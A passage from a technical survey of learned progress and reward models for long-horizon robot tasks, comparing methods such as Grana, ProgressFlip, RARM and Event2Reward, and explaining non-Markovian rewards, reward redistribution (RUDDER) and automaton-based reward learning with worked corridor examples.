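| Task | Subtasks (up to) | SARM | SARM2 | Robometer | Grana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
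| Circuit | 3 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Fire truck | 9 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Airplane | 9 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Red car | 10 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

A separate test isolated the effect of dividing a task into stages. Without pretraining, the same base model had an error of 0.46 subtasks on the airplane when it predicted whole-task progress directly and 0.38 when it predicted the stage and the progress within it. With no labelled recordings of the red car task, OpenAI's GPT-6 had its error fall from 1.58 to 0.52 subtasks. So the division makes predictions more accurate, even though the model sometimes picks the wrong stage.

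The policy gains are less certain, because each test on the long tasks had only 12 attempts. Cao and colleagues started with a policy that succeeded 25% of the time on both the airplane and the red car, then added 12 recordings in which a person had corrected the robot. Imitation weighted by Grana reached 58% on both tasks, compared with 42% for unweighted imitation of the same data. Weighting by SARM2 gave 33% on the airplane and 42% on the car. In a second round, where all the new recordings were successes, imitation weighted by Grana reached 75% and 67%, compared with 50% and 42% without weights. Over both rounds and both tasks, the Grana policies succeeded in 31 of 48 attempts and the unweighted ones in 21 of 48.

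These policies imitated recorded actions, so they couldn't have learned to exploit the reward by hovering. The experiments therefore don't show whether an agent that maximised Grana's score by trial and error would stall. Grana also uses later frames to score each moment, which works for recordings but not for a robot that needs its reward immediately.

Grana can also detect a stall while the robot is working. In a test on assembling a toy tractor, a smaller version of the reward model monitored the camera feed and switched on a planner when progress had not increased for several seconds or the robot skipped a step. The planner generated four possible continuations, and the robot carried out the one with the highest predicted progress. Without further training, the same policy completed 9 of 10 assemblies with this help, compared with 2 of 10 without it.

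### Finding the stages without labels

GORDON finds the stages from unlabelled videos. It describes each frame as a graph of objects and the distances between them, and leaves out the robot so that arm movements don't look like progress. A network learns to place similar moments from different demonstrations close together. The reward is the negative of the distance between the current scene and the average final scene.

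On long tasks this reward rises in steps, for example when the box opens or a shoe lands in it. Protopapa and colleagues cut the demonstrations at these steps and trained a new reward and policy for each piece. In the three tasks they plotted, the cuts lay close to the true stage endings. The method needed only 25 demonstrations per task, but the simulator supplied the objects' exact positions and types, which a real camera system would have to detect.

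Even within a stage, distance to the goal was not a sufficient reward. Without a bonus for finishing, the policies for the shoe task opened the box in 86% of tests, placed the first shoe in 2.5% and never placed the second. Protopapa and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise the end of each stage and added a bonus to the reward when its confidence was high. The three success rates rose to 99%, 99% and 95%. A scene with a shoe just above the box is very close to the final scene, so the agent needed a clear signal that it had finished the stage.

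### High scores for failed behaviour

Dividing a task limits how much a setback can distort the total, but the model still has to detect the setback. *RARM* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) compared a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth. It scored both attempts with several progress models, adding a point each time a model's estimate reached a new high. The failed attempt earned 97% as many points as the successful one under GVL, 88% under Robometer and 82% under VIP. An agent trained on such a reward would have little reason to prefer success, though the comparison covers only one pair of attempts.

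*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test made from 1,101 robot videos of 90 tasks. Unsuccessful attempts make up 60% of the videos. Robometer's progress estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points on successful attempts and 26 on unsuccessful ones. Its final score fell in the correct third of the scale in only 55% of the videos.

Time labels appear to be a large part of the problem. Liu and colleagues trained the same architecture once on time labels and once on labels for what the robot had achieved, and the achievement labels roughly halved the error. Their model, Yuheng, places each new frame on a scale made of key frames from one successful demonstration, and its training data also included failed attempts. The larger version was off by about 9 points on successful attempts and 10 on unsuccessful ones.

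Value-order correlation, which checks whether scores rise during a successful run, doesn't reveal this fault. In *ProgressFlip*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained several models on their own tasks and tested them on real-robot recordings in which a person had taken over from a failing policy. STEAM works much like TimeRewarder and also uses reversed videos as examples of failure.

| Model | Value-order correlation | Score drops in a failure | Score is higher in the recovery than in the failure |
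|---|---|---|---|
| TimeRewarder | 99.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% |
| SARM | 99.7% | 50.6% | 58.3% |
| STEAM | 99.6% | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| ProgressFlip | 99.9% | 85.4% | 80.2% |

All four models ordered successful runs almost perfectly, but TimeRewarder and SARM detected failures only about half the time. A reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the hand lowering it neatly, which looks very different from a cup slipping out of the gripper.

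### Learning from human takeovers

ProgressFlip gets its examples of failure from operator takeovers. When engineers improve a robot policy, an operator often watches it work and takes control when it gets into trouble. The time of each takeover separates a stretch of failure from a stretch of recovery, so no one has to label the frames afterwards. An AI agent divides the recordings into stages, and the failure stretch runs from the start of the stage in which the takeover happens to the takeover itself.

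The model looks at two frames, i and j, and predicts the number of steps of progress between them, scaled to a score Δ between −1 and 1. In demonstrations and recoveries, the correct answer is the number of steps that actually passed. In a failure the correct answer is unknown, because the robot may have stalled, wandered or undone its work. Gu and colleagues therefore train only the sign, with the loss

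$$\max(0,\ \Delta + m)$$

where m is a small positive margin. With a margin of 0.1, a prediction of 0.05 has a loss of 0.15, and any prediction of −0.1 or lower has none. Stalling thus gets a slightly negative score.

The sign-only loss mattered most on the table-clearing task. With it, the score dropped in 100% of failures in this test, compared with 54% when Gu and colleagues instead treated each failure as running exactly backward in time. When the recordings were not divided into stages, everything before a takeover counted as failure, including stages the robot had completed well. Training then did not converge on the table task, and on the other real task, making a whiskey sour, the rate of drops fell from 99% to 49%. Even with stages, some good work must still count as failure, because a robot may work well for ten seconds of a stage before it goes wrong.

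Gu and colleagues train a policy by weighting each recorded action by its progress score and by the difficulty of its stage. They estimate difficulty as the policy's failure rate after reaching the stage, (failures + 1)/(visits + 2). Suppose a policy fails 19 of 40 times in a short stage that makes up 10% of the frames, and 1 of 40 times in each of the others. The difficulties are 0.48 and 0.05. If progress scores are similar across stages, the short stage gets about 31% of the training weight instead of 10%.

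The evaluation included 50 attempts at each of four simulated tasks and 30 at each of the two real ones. Making a whiskey sour has 17 stages and clearing the table has 21, and each task takes a little over two minutes. All the policies in this table used the same data and weighting formula, so only the reward model differs.

| Reward model | Whiskey sour | Clearing a table | Average of six tasks |
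|---|---|---|---|
| TimeRewarder | 23% | 43% | 47% |
| SARM | 30% | 47% | 50% |
| STEAM | 60% | 63% | 59% |
| ProgressFlip | 77% | 90% | 71% |

More accurate failure detection was associated with better policies. ProgressFlip did no better than STEAM at pouring a liquid, with both reaching 52%. An operator has to step in before the liquid spills, so recordings of this task contain few real failures to learn from.

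Weighting by stage difficulty accounts for much of the final result. On the two real tasks, a policy that imitated the recordings with takeovers, without progress scores, succeeded 38% of the time on average. Adding ProgressFlip's scores with SARM's weighting method raised this to 57%, and also weighting by stage difficulty raised it to 83%. Ordinary imitation succeeded only 3% of the time, but it is a poor baseline because that policy learned from the demonstrations alone.

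### Paying only for confident progress

RARM needs no examples of failure and gives no reward when it is unsure. It compares the robot's last few frames with short clips from one successful demonstration and uses the position of the best match, between 0 and 1, as its progress estimate. The comparison network learns from ordinary videos, with no robot data, to match clips from the same part of a video and to reject clips from elsewhere or the same clips played backward.

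Let π be the position of the best match and p the highest position that RARM has accepted so far in the episode. The reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the match is confident and } \pi_t > p_{t-1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and p moves up to π whenever the agent gets the reward. Yang and colleagues set the threshold for confidence by comparing the demonstration with itself. They chose this rule because failures usually showed up as poor matches to every part of the demonstration, rather than as good matches to an earlier part. In the cloth-folding pair, the failed attempt collected half as many points as the successful one. Without the confidence test it collected 1.89 times as many.

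Under this rule, an agent gets no reward for hovering or for repeating earlier progress. It isn't penalized for dropping an object, but it gets no reward for picking the object up again until it gets further than before. If RARM is confidently wrong and accepts a position of 0.9 when the robot is at 0.2, the agent gets no progress reward for the next 70% of the task. The rule also gives one point for a jump of any size, so an agent that finds a shortcut may get less reward than one that follows the demonstration closely.

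In these experiments, agents learned from the reward by trial and error rather than through the weighted imitation used with Grana and ProgressFlip. In simulation, Yang and colleagues trained agents from scratch on nine tasks for a million steps each, with five runs per task, and RARM did best overall. Each reward model had an accompanying success signal. On longer tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, agents succeeded 96% of the time when trained with RARM and 49% when trained with Robometer. When the experimenters knocked the arm 20 centimetres off course partway through, the rates fell to 48% with RARM and 24% with Robometer.

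A pretrained policy was trained further on a real two-armed robot, with 90 attempts at each of four tasks. The table gives the number of successes in 30 test attempts.

| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

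In the handover task, training with Robometer led to fewer successes than training with the success signal alone, so a misleading dense reward can be worse than a sparse one. In clothes folding, the policy almost never completed all three stages by chance, and RARM's rewards for partial folds helped most. After 30 training attempts, however, RARM and Robometer both had 4 successes in 30.

RARM is not suited to repetitive tasks, because a repeated view can match the wrong place in the demonstration.

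### Labels for what went wrong

People can often see easily that a robot has lost progress but find it hard to say how much. *Event2Reward* uses labels that record only the direction of the change. In successful runs, annotators mark stalls and losses that the robot later recovered from. In failed runs, they mark the point after which the robot made no further progress, and losses from which it never recovered.

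The model keeps elapsed-time labels for smooth successful runs and learns comparisons from the marked events. For a loss followed by a recovery, the penalty on the predicted progress p during the loss is

$$\left[\max\left(0,\ p - \min(p_{\text{before}},\, p_{\text{recovered}}) + m\right)\right]^2$$

Suppose the model predicts 0.6 before the robot drops a cup and 0.55 after it picks the cup up again, and the margin m is 0.1. The model's predictions between the drop and the pickup must then be 0.45 or lower to avoid a penalty.

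Both kinds of label were necessary. In a test on four simulated tasks, policies trained with time labels alone averaged a 19.6% success rate over training, and adding the comparisons raised it to 36.7%. Adding preferences between whole runs instead left it at 19.4%. A model that continued its training on comparisons alone got more of them right, but its predictions hardly varied within a run, so the reward was almost flat. Even the combined model satisfied only 54% of the comparisons in recordings with unrecovered losses, up from 42% with time labels alone.

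*Event2Reward* adds its progress estimate to the task's own success reward as a shaping potential, which it sets to zero at the end of each episode. Errors in such a potential shouldn't make waiting the best policy. On 40 LIBERO tasks, average success was 62.5%, compared with 48.0% for Robometer and 44.4% for the success reward alone. Real robots also trained for 30 minutes on each of six tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 tests per run. Success averaged 60.0% on the three precise insertion tasks and 90.0% on the other three, compared with 37.8% and 81.7% for Robometer.

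RoboBrain 2.5 (2026), a general model for robots, expresses setbacks as relative progress between −1 and 1. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, use the same kind of scale in their model NimCritic. If progress goes from a to p, the relative change is

$$d = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p-a}{1-a} & \text{if } p \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{p-a}{a} & \text{if } p < a \end{cases}$$

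A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half of the remaining distance and gives 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half of what the robot had achieved and gives −0.5. If a model applies these changes one after another, its progress estimate always stays between 0 and 1.

An engineer should convert the changes back to ordinary progress before using them as a reward. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 gives a change of 0.6, but going back gives only −0.375, so an agent rewarded with these numbers directly would gain 0.225 on each round trip. A round trip gives a net gain whenever the two levels add up to more than 1, which happens mostly in the later part of a task.

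### What the labels cost

Stage labels and takeovers bring back some of the manual work that learned rewards were meant to save. Grana's annotators needed 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for scoring progress directly and 1.1 for marking only the stage boundaries. The airplane and car recordings last three to five minutes, so labelling 15 of them takes about one to two hours and labelling 100 roughly 8 to 12. The policy experiments on these tasks used reward models trained on 100 labelled recordings, while the first policy learned from only 20 demonstrations. Cao and colleagues did not test whether collecting more demonstrations in that time would have helped the policy as much.

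Of the other methods, ProgressFlip requires an operator to watch the robot and step in, although many teams already do this to improve their policies. Adapting *Event2Reward* to a new real-robot task requires five successful attempts and five imperfect ones, and labelling the imperfect ones takes about a minute in total. But its earlier training drew on about 100,000 raw recordings that both people and a language model inspected. RARM takes the least effort to apply of these methods, because it needs only one demonstration per task.

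Researchers have responded to this objection by automating the labelling. VLLR (2026) uses a language model to split an instruction into subtasks and a vision-language model to judge progress through them. For NimCritic, a vision-language model divides videos into subtasks and actions, and a fixed rule computes progress from them. A completed action earns full credit, and a failed attempt temporarily earns half credit. If the robot later knocks over a block it has placed, it loses the credit for placing it. People checked only a sample of the 857 hours of training video, but they checked the timing in all 300 recordings of LOOM, a benchmark for long tasks.

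Automatic labels vary in quality. On LOOM's multi-stage recordings, the best of three vision-language models produced stages that overlapped well with the human-checked ones (0.80, where 1 is perfect), but it scored only 0.41 for exact boundaries. The boundary test is strict because a boundary has to lie within 5% of a typical stage's length, which is less than a second for most recordings. For the events in *Event2Reward*, the language model and the human annotators agreed on the main category in 88% of 8,146 recordings.

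Automatic judgements can also be slow and expensive. Without any labelled recordings of the red car task, GPT-6 picked the right stage 87% of the time, compared with 95% for Grana with 15 labelled recordings. GPT-6 took 42 seconds per judgement, while Grana took 0.16 seconds. Scoring one recording of under six minutes with GPT-6 cost about 38 dollars.

On LOOM's multi-stage recordings, NimCritic's scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the reference progress, whether the video ran forward or backward. Giving Robometer the same automatic stages raised its combined score for the two directions from 0 to 0.79. Part of this gain comes from the stage structure itself, since adding up finished stages puts later stages above earlier ones even if the model judges each stage poorly.

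The rule for adding up the stages can also overstate progress when a robot stalls. It weights each stage by its number of frames in the recording, so a stage the robot never began has zero weight. A robot that reached the drawer handle and stopped could therefore get a total close to 1, although NimCritic separately judges whether the whole task is complete. The rule also keeps the final score of each earlier stage fixed, so a later accident can't lower it, even though the training labels account for such accidents.

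NimCritic did much worse on the Yuheng benchmark, where its estimates were off by 24 points on successful attempts and 37 on unsuccessful ones, the largest average error of any model in the comparison. Liu and colleagues designed that benchmark alongside their own model, which also received a reference demonstration for every task, while NimCritic received only the instruction. LOOM, in turn, favours NimCritic because it uses the same rules for computing progress and draws most of its videos from collections that also appear in NimCritic's training data. Xu and colleagues tested NimCritic on predicting progress and finding successful runs, but did not train a policy on its scores.

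## Reward models that read the whole trajectory

A stage number helps because it records what the robot has already done, which the current camera image may not show. In some tasks, no reward based on the current view alone can be right, because the correct reward depends on what happened earlier. The standard example is a task in which the agent needs a key to open a locked door.

In the same eleven-cell corridor, the agent starts in cell 5, with a key in cell 0 and a door in cell 10. The agent gets one try at the door, which earns 1 if it has the key and 0 if it doesn't, and then the episode ends. The agent observes only its position, so its observation at the door is the same with or without the key.

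A reward function that depends only on position must give the same score for reaching the door with the key as without it. If the agent had the key in half of the recorded arrivals, the score that minimizes squared error is 0.5. An agent trained on this function walks straight to the door, because fetching the key takes ten more steps and earns no extra reward.

Rewarding the agent for reaching the key doesn't help, because the trip from cell 5 to the key and back is a loop. Any reward that depends only on position gives the same total for this loop every time. If the first trip is worthwhile, so is the second, and the agent keeps going back to the key for as long as time allows. Otherwise, the agent never fetches the key. The same argument holds with discounting.

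The remedy is a memory variable h, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the agent enters cell 0. The state is now the pair of position and h, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for trying the door when h = 1. The trip to the key is no longer a loop, because it starts in state (5, 0) and ends in state (5, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy's return is 0.23 from (5, 0) and 0.66 from (5, 1).

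A reward is non-Markovian if it depends on the history of the episode. Adding the right memory variable to the state makes it an ordinary reward, as a record of the collected flags did in Klassen's grid. A programmer knows that the key matters here, but with a learned reward function, which events to record must be learned from data.

### Learning what to remember

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, fitted the reward and the memory together. Their model of a trajectory's return G is

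$$G = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, h_t) \quad\text{with}\quad h_t = \delta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_t)$$

where δ is the rule that updates the memory h after each step. The training data give only one score for each whole trajectory. Multiple-instance learning deals with data of this kind, in which one label covers a bag of items and the model has to infer what each item contributed. Early and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next. They trained it to minimise the squared error between the predicted and the labelled return.

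One of their five tasks was a version of the key problem. The agent observed its position in a square room and earned a reward of 1 for each step in a treasure zone, but only if it had first visited a key zone. On new trajectories, a model without memory predicted the return with a squared error of 7.8, compared with 0.4 for the best design overall. That design's memory held only two numbers, and plotting them showed separate groups for moments with and without the key.

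Predicting the return well didn't guarantee good rewards for the individual steps. The best design produced a reward at every step and added them up to predict the return, so training adjusted the rewards themselves. Another design learned to predict only the return, and Early and colleagues computed each reward by subtracting one prediction from the next. In the key task, this design predicted the return slightly better than the best design, but its error in the rewards was about ten times as large.

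This difference had a clear effect on the longest task, a 500-step version of the game Lunar Lander. The craft had to land, spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off and hover. Agents trained on any of the three memory models learned to land and collect the full reward for it. Only those trained on the best design reliably learned to hover, and the others almost never earned any reward for it. A faulty memory model can therefore also produce an agent that does the first part of a task but not the second.

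A program generated all the labels. To imitate human mistakes, Early and colleagues swapped labels between trajectories. In nearly every test, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best design did as badly as the memoryless model with perfect labels. They did not test the design with human raters, who usually compare clips rather than score whole trajectories.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, brought memory to comparisons. A transformer reads a segment σ of H steps and produces two numbers for each step, a reward and a weight. The segment's score is

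$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

and the probability of choosing a segment follows from the scores, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward r̂ at step t depends on the segment up to that step. The weight w depends on the whole segment, and the weights add up to 1. A rater who mainly notices the moment when a robot falls over can therefore give that moment most of the weight.

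Kim and colleagues themselves compared three-second clips of 100 steps each and trained agents offline on recorded data. In the table, a score of 100 represents expert performance on the maze and locomotion tasks, and the robot-arm figures are success rates in percent.

| Reward | Medium mazes | Large mazes | Hopping and walking | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own reward | 71.0 | 46.6 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
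| Learned from the current step only | 25.3 | 15.1 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Learned with an LSTM | 41.5 | 7.1 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 67.7 | 31.0 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

A one-legged robot trained with the Preference Transformer also learned to do a double backflip from 300 comparisons, while one trained with a reward based only on the current step did not. A robot in mid-air looks the same in its first rotation as in its second, so this task does require memory.

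It is less clear that memory explains the maze results. When a program labelled the clips by their total benchmark reward, the history was irrelevant to the labels, but the Preference Transformer still averaged 50.0 in the mazes, compared with 26.3 for the reward based on the current step. Kim and colleagues suggest that the Preference Transformer uses the history to produce a better-shaped reward.

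The agent also never receives the weights. During training it gets r̂ at each step, computed from the last 100 steps, so a moment's weight doesn't increase its reward, even if that moment decided the rater's choice. If the agent picked up a key 101 steps ago, the reward model has no record of it.

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

When the final score is correct but arrives long after the action that earned it, redistribution spreads the score over the earlier steps. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trained an LSTM to predict the return of the whole episode at every step. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction.

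Suppose the agent in the corridor is new to the task and rarely picks up the key, but always opens the door when it does. The prediction is then close to 0 until the agent picks up the key and 1 from then on.

| Moment | Original reward | Predicted return | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 1 to 4, walking to the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 5, picking up the key | 0 | 1 | 1 |
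| Steps 6 to 14, walking to the door | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 15, opening the door | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The whole reward now comes ten steps earlier. The agent no longer has to connect a reward at the door to an action in cell 1, so learning to fetch the key can be much faster.

The numbers change as the agent improves. Once it gets the key in 80% of episodes, the prediction starts at 0.8. Picking up the key then adds only 0.2, and reaching the door without it subtracts 0.8. In the ideal case, the expected reward for a step is the difference between successive Q-values,

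$$Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

where Q is the expected return under the original, delayed reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that under this redistribution the expected future reward is always zero. Estimating the value of an action then requires only the average of its immediate reward.

The RUDDER paper also proves that redistributing reward leaves the best policies unchanged as long as each episode's total reward stays the same. The LSTM can be wrong, so RUDDER keeps the total correct by adding a correction after the last step, equal to the true return minus the sum of the redistributed rewards. For example, an agent that picks up the key but then runs out of time gets 1 at the key and −1 at the end, for a total of 0.

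The proof and the experiments assume no discounting, and this protection depends on that assumption. With a discount factor of 0.99, a correction that arrives 900 steps after the key keeps only about 0.01% of its weight. The agent would then have a strong reason to fetch the key and almost none to open the door, at least until the LSTM learned from such episodes that the key is worth less. The correction also requires a true final reward. If the final score is a learned function that overrates hovering, redistribution preserves the error.

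RUDDER resembles potential-based shaping with the predicted return as the potential, but it replaces the delayed reward, whereas shaping leaves that reward at the end and adds others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared the two in a small grid where only the first two of 20 moves affected the return. The right moves brought an immediate reward of −50 and a final reward of 150. RUDDER learned faster than three kinds of shaping, and its advantage in learning time grew exponentially with the delay.

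Adding RUDDER to PPO raised the final score in 29 of 52 Atari games and lowered it in the other 23. The gains were largest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the redistributed reward appeared when the player steered the ball. The LSTM had trouble with very long sequences, so the researchers trained it on chunks of 500 frames, although an episode could last 108,000. They also warn that redistribution can create spurious rewards.

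Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, avoided processing the whole episode in sequence. Their agent stores a representation of every state it has visited in the episode. It learns, by minimising the squared error, to predict the current reward as

$$\hat r_t = b(s_t) + g(s_t)\left[c(s_0) + c(s_1) + \dots + c(s_{t-1})\right]$$

Here b is the part of the reward that the current state explains, and c(s_k) is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and determines whether earlier states matter now. The agent trains on αc(s_t) + βr_t, where α and β weight the predicted contribution and the actual reward. The agent therefore receives the credit for a state as soon as it reaches it.

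In their version of the key task, the agent has 15 steps to find a key, then 60 steps to collect apples worth 1 each, then 10 steps to open a door worth 5. A standard agent learned to collect the apples but not to fetch the key consistently. An agent with synthetic returns learned both. The contribution c rose sharply when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero for the apples, which b could explain.

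In the Atari game Skiing, the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the episode. The agent with synthetic returns reached human level in under 1.5 billion steps, whereas the best earlier agent needed 43.5 billion. These figures come from the best training runs, and results varied a lot between runs. The method also has no equivalent of RUDDER's correction. An agent that gets credit for the key keeps that credit even if it never opens the door, so the guarantee about the best policies doesn't apply.

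Simpler methods divide the final reward equally, which would give each of the 15 steps in the corridor 1/15. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) generalises this by fitting the return from a random subset of steps. If the subset is a single step, the method reduces to equal shares. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), the subset size trades the complexity of the problem against the accuracy of the estimate.

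Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, treat scores for single steps, stretches of an episode and whole episodes as one problem. They prove that the best policies stay the same if the rewards inside each scored stretch, or bag, add up to its score. Even dividing the score equally among the steps satisfies this condition, so the choice of division affects how fast the agent learns but not which policies are best. Their transformer uses both earlier and later steps in the bag to estimate each step's share. Because a fitted network matches the scores only approximately, the guarantee is approximate in practice.

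Redistribution also requires memory. Suppose every recorded agent that entered cell 0 of the corridor did so only once, left immediately and then opened the door. A reward function that depends only on position can then fit every return perfectly by assigning 1 to cell 0 and 0 to every other cell. An agent trained on this function will stay in cell 0 and collect 1 at every step. The reward learned from scratch in the tomato-watering task failed in the same way.

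*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) applied redistribution to learning from comparisons. The method divides the learned reward's predicted total for a clip among the clip's steps. Verma and Metcalf trained a transformer to predict the next state and used its attention weights to measure each step's importance. If a clip has a predicted total of 5 and one step gets 20% of the attention, that step's target reward is 1. An extra loss term pulls the learned rewards toward these targets.

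With the same number of synthetic comparisons, this raised the average score from 0.56 to 0.66 on simulated arm tasks and from 0.48 to 0.59 on locomotion tasks, where 1 is the level of an agent trained on the true reward. In a separate test, dividing the total equally helped little or not at all, so the gain depended on finding the important steps.

However, the fitted reward still depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot solve the key problem. The attention weights can also be highest on preparatory steps, as in a clip from Montezuma's Revenge where they peaked as the player lined up to leap from a platform. An agent rewarded for lining up could do so repeatedly to collect more reward. Verma and Metcalf did not test whether this happens because they did not train agents on that game.

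The same ideas have spread to language models. *RED* (2024) gives each token a reward equal to the change in a reward model's score when that token is added. *RREDCoT* (2026) redistributes the reward over segments of a model's reasoning. It also warns that several recent training methods change which policy is best because they reshape rewards without preserving the total.

### Writing the history down as an automaton

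When someone knows the order of the subtasks, the memory doesn't have to be learned from data. It can be an automaton, which is a diagram with a few states and rules for moving between them. For the corridor, the automaton has three states: no key, key, and door open. The agent's full state is then its position together with the automaton's state.

A reward machine adds a numerical reward to each transition of the automaton, for example 1 for picking up the key and 1 for opening the door. As with the achievements in Craftax, the agent can earn each of these rewards only once per episode. But an engineer still has to choose the rewards, and if the automaton contains loops, the agent could exploit badly chosen ones.

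Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use the automaton only to rank trajectories and then learn the reward from the rankings. In the main version, a trajectory τ gets the score

$$\text{score}(\tau) = w_s N_s(\tau) - w_d\, d(\tau)$$

where N_s is the number of subtasks completed in the right order and d is the distance from the end of the trajectory to the next subtask. The weight w_s is much larger than w_d, so completed subtasks come first. With weights of 100 and 1, an agent that has the key and stops in cell 6 scores 100 − 4 = 96. An agent that never fetched the key and stops in cell 9 scores −9, because the next subtask is nine cells behind it. A ranking by distance to the door would prefer the second agent.

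A network then learns a reward for each combination of position, automaton state and action, so that the better trajectory in each pair has the higher return. Alinejad and colleagues either fit this reward once or keep updating it with new trajectories as the agent learns.

Their theorem gives a bound on how much true return the resulting policy π̂ loses. With high probability,

$$V_{R^*}(\hat\pi) \ge \max_{\pi} V_{R^*}(\pi) - (\varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_t)$$

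where R* is the true return, ε_r is the error in the learned return and ε_t covers rare trajectories with larger errors. The proof makes four assumptions. The automaton's rankings must agree with the true return by some minimum margin, and the network must be able to represent that ranking. The learned return must be within ε_r of the true return on most trajectories. Finally, the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and there must be finitely many of both.

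The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption. Rankings alone can't guarantee that it holds, because multiplying all the learned rewards by ten leaves every ranking the same but moves the returns far from their true values. The assumption also concerns the trajectories in the training data, and an optimised policy may produce different ones. The theorem therefore gives little protection against an agent that finds an error in the learned reward.

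An unfinished trajectory also ranks higher if it ends near the next subtask. The fitted reward function could then give the agent reward for being near the door, much as reward functions learned from human choices do, although the automaton at least ensures that this happens only after the agent has the key.

In the experiments, the updated version learned most efficiently in two of four grid worlds, and both versions were competitive in the other two. Both also beat a reward machine and a hand-written reward in two larger tasks, including a simulated warehouse robot with five subtasks in a fixed order. The main drawbacks are that someone has to write the automaton and that a program has to recognise each event. Alinejad and colleagues also assume that the agent can observe the full state, which a robot with a camera usually can't do.

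### The policy needs the same memory

Even a perfect history-dependent reward is not enough if the policy can't tell the histories apart. In cells 1 to 5 of the corridor, the agent should walk left until it has the key and then walk right. A policy that receives only the position has to choose one direction for each cell. If it always walks left in these cells, it reaches the key in cell 0 and then shuttles between cells 0 and 1 until time runs out.

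Early and colleagues found that agents trained on the true reward did poorly in their tasks without access to the information that the reward depended on. The researchers therefore gave the policy the reward model's memory as an extra input. In two of the five tasks, agents trained this way beat agents that had the true reward and the true memory variable. The risk of sharing the memory is that if it wrongly records that the agent has the key, the policy heads for the door and the reward model gives it reward for trying.

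Kim and colleagues got the opposite result. Their main agents had no memory, and when they added the previous step's predicted reward as an input, the average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in the mazes and from 83.7 to 76.9 in the locomotion tasks. They suggest that the learning algorithm's settings were tuned for agents without memory. A single number is also a poor summary of the past. These benchmarks hardly test whether a policy can remember, because agents without memory did well on them.

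### Longer segments and longer tasks

A reward model can learn a connection between two events only if its training data show both. In Raposo and colleagues' key task, the agent picks up the key by step 15 and opens the door after step 75, so a clip must cover at least 62 steps to include both. At 15 steps per second, the usual one- to two-second clips cover 15 to 30 steps. If the agent doesn't visibly carry the key, the model can't learn from these clips that the key matters, however many it is trained on.

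A longer segment can include both an early step and the later reward that depends on it, but the link between them is harder to find. A 500-step clip has 20 times as many steps as a 25-step clip but still gets only one label, and most of those steps made no difference. Tang and colleagues found that dividing a bag's reward among its steps became harder as the bags grew longer, although their transformer held up better than earlier methods. With an automaton, the segments can stay short because the automaton's state at the start of each one summarises what came before.

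Tests with long segments have gone fairly well. Verma and Metcalf lengthened their segments from 50 to 200 steps with little change in performance. In *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which used 1,000-step episodes, agents received a score only once every 5 to 500 steps. The score was not a simple sum of the rewards for each step, and in one version it mostly reflected the best steps. A transformer that added up weighted, history-dependent rewards did better than the other methods.

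But most of these tasks involve robots that walk, run or balance, where a good stretch consists of many similar good steps. A model can do well on them without connecting a decisive event to a reward hundreds of steps later.

The evidence is weaker for tasks much longer than the training segments. In the medium mazes, agents trained with the Preference Transformer reached 95% of the score of agents trained on the benchmark's own reward. In the large mazes they reached only 67%, even though Kim and colleagues used ten times as many comparisons there. The large mazes are also harder to navigate, so the drop may not come from the 100-step limit on the model's input. None of these studies tested this directly by training a reward model on short episodes and then moving the door further from the key.

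The closest evidence comes from Alinejad and colleagues, who enlarged their grid worlds from 5–8 cells on a side to 10–20. They averaged the values an agent had learned in the small world for each automaton transition, and used these averages to help rank trajectories in the large one. Agents learned faster with the averages than without them. The automaton was the same in both worlds, so longer walks between subtasks did not require the agent to remember completed ones for longer.

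## Progress rewards for language-model agents

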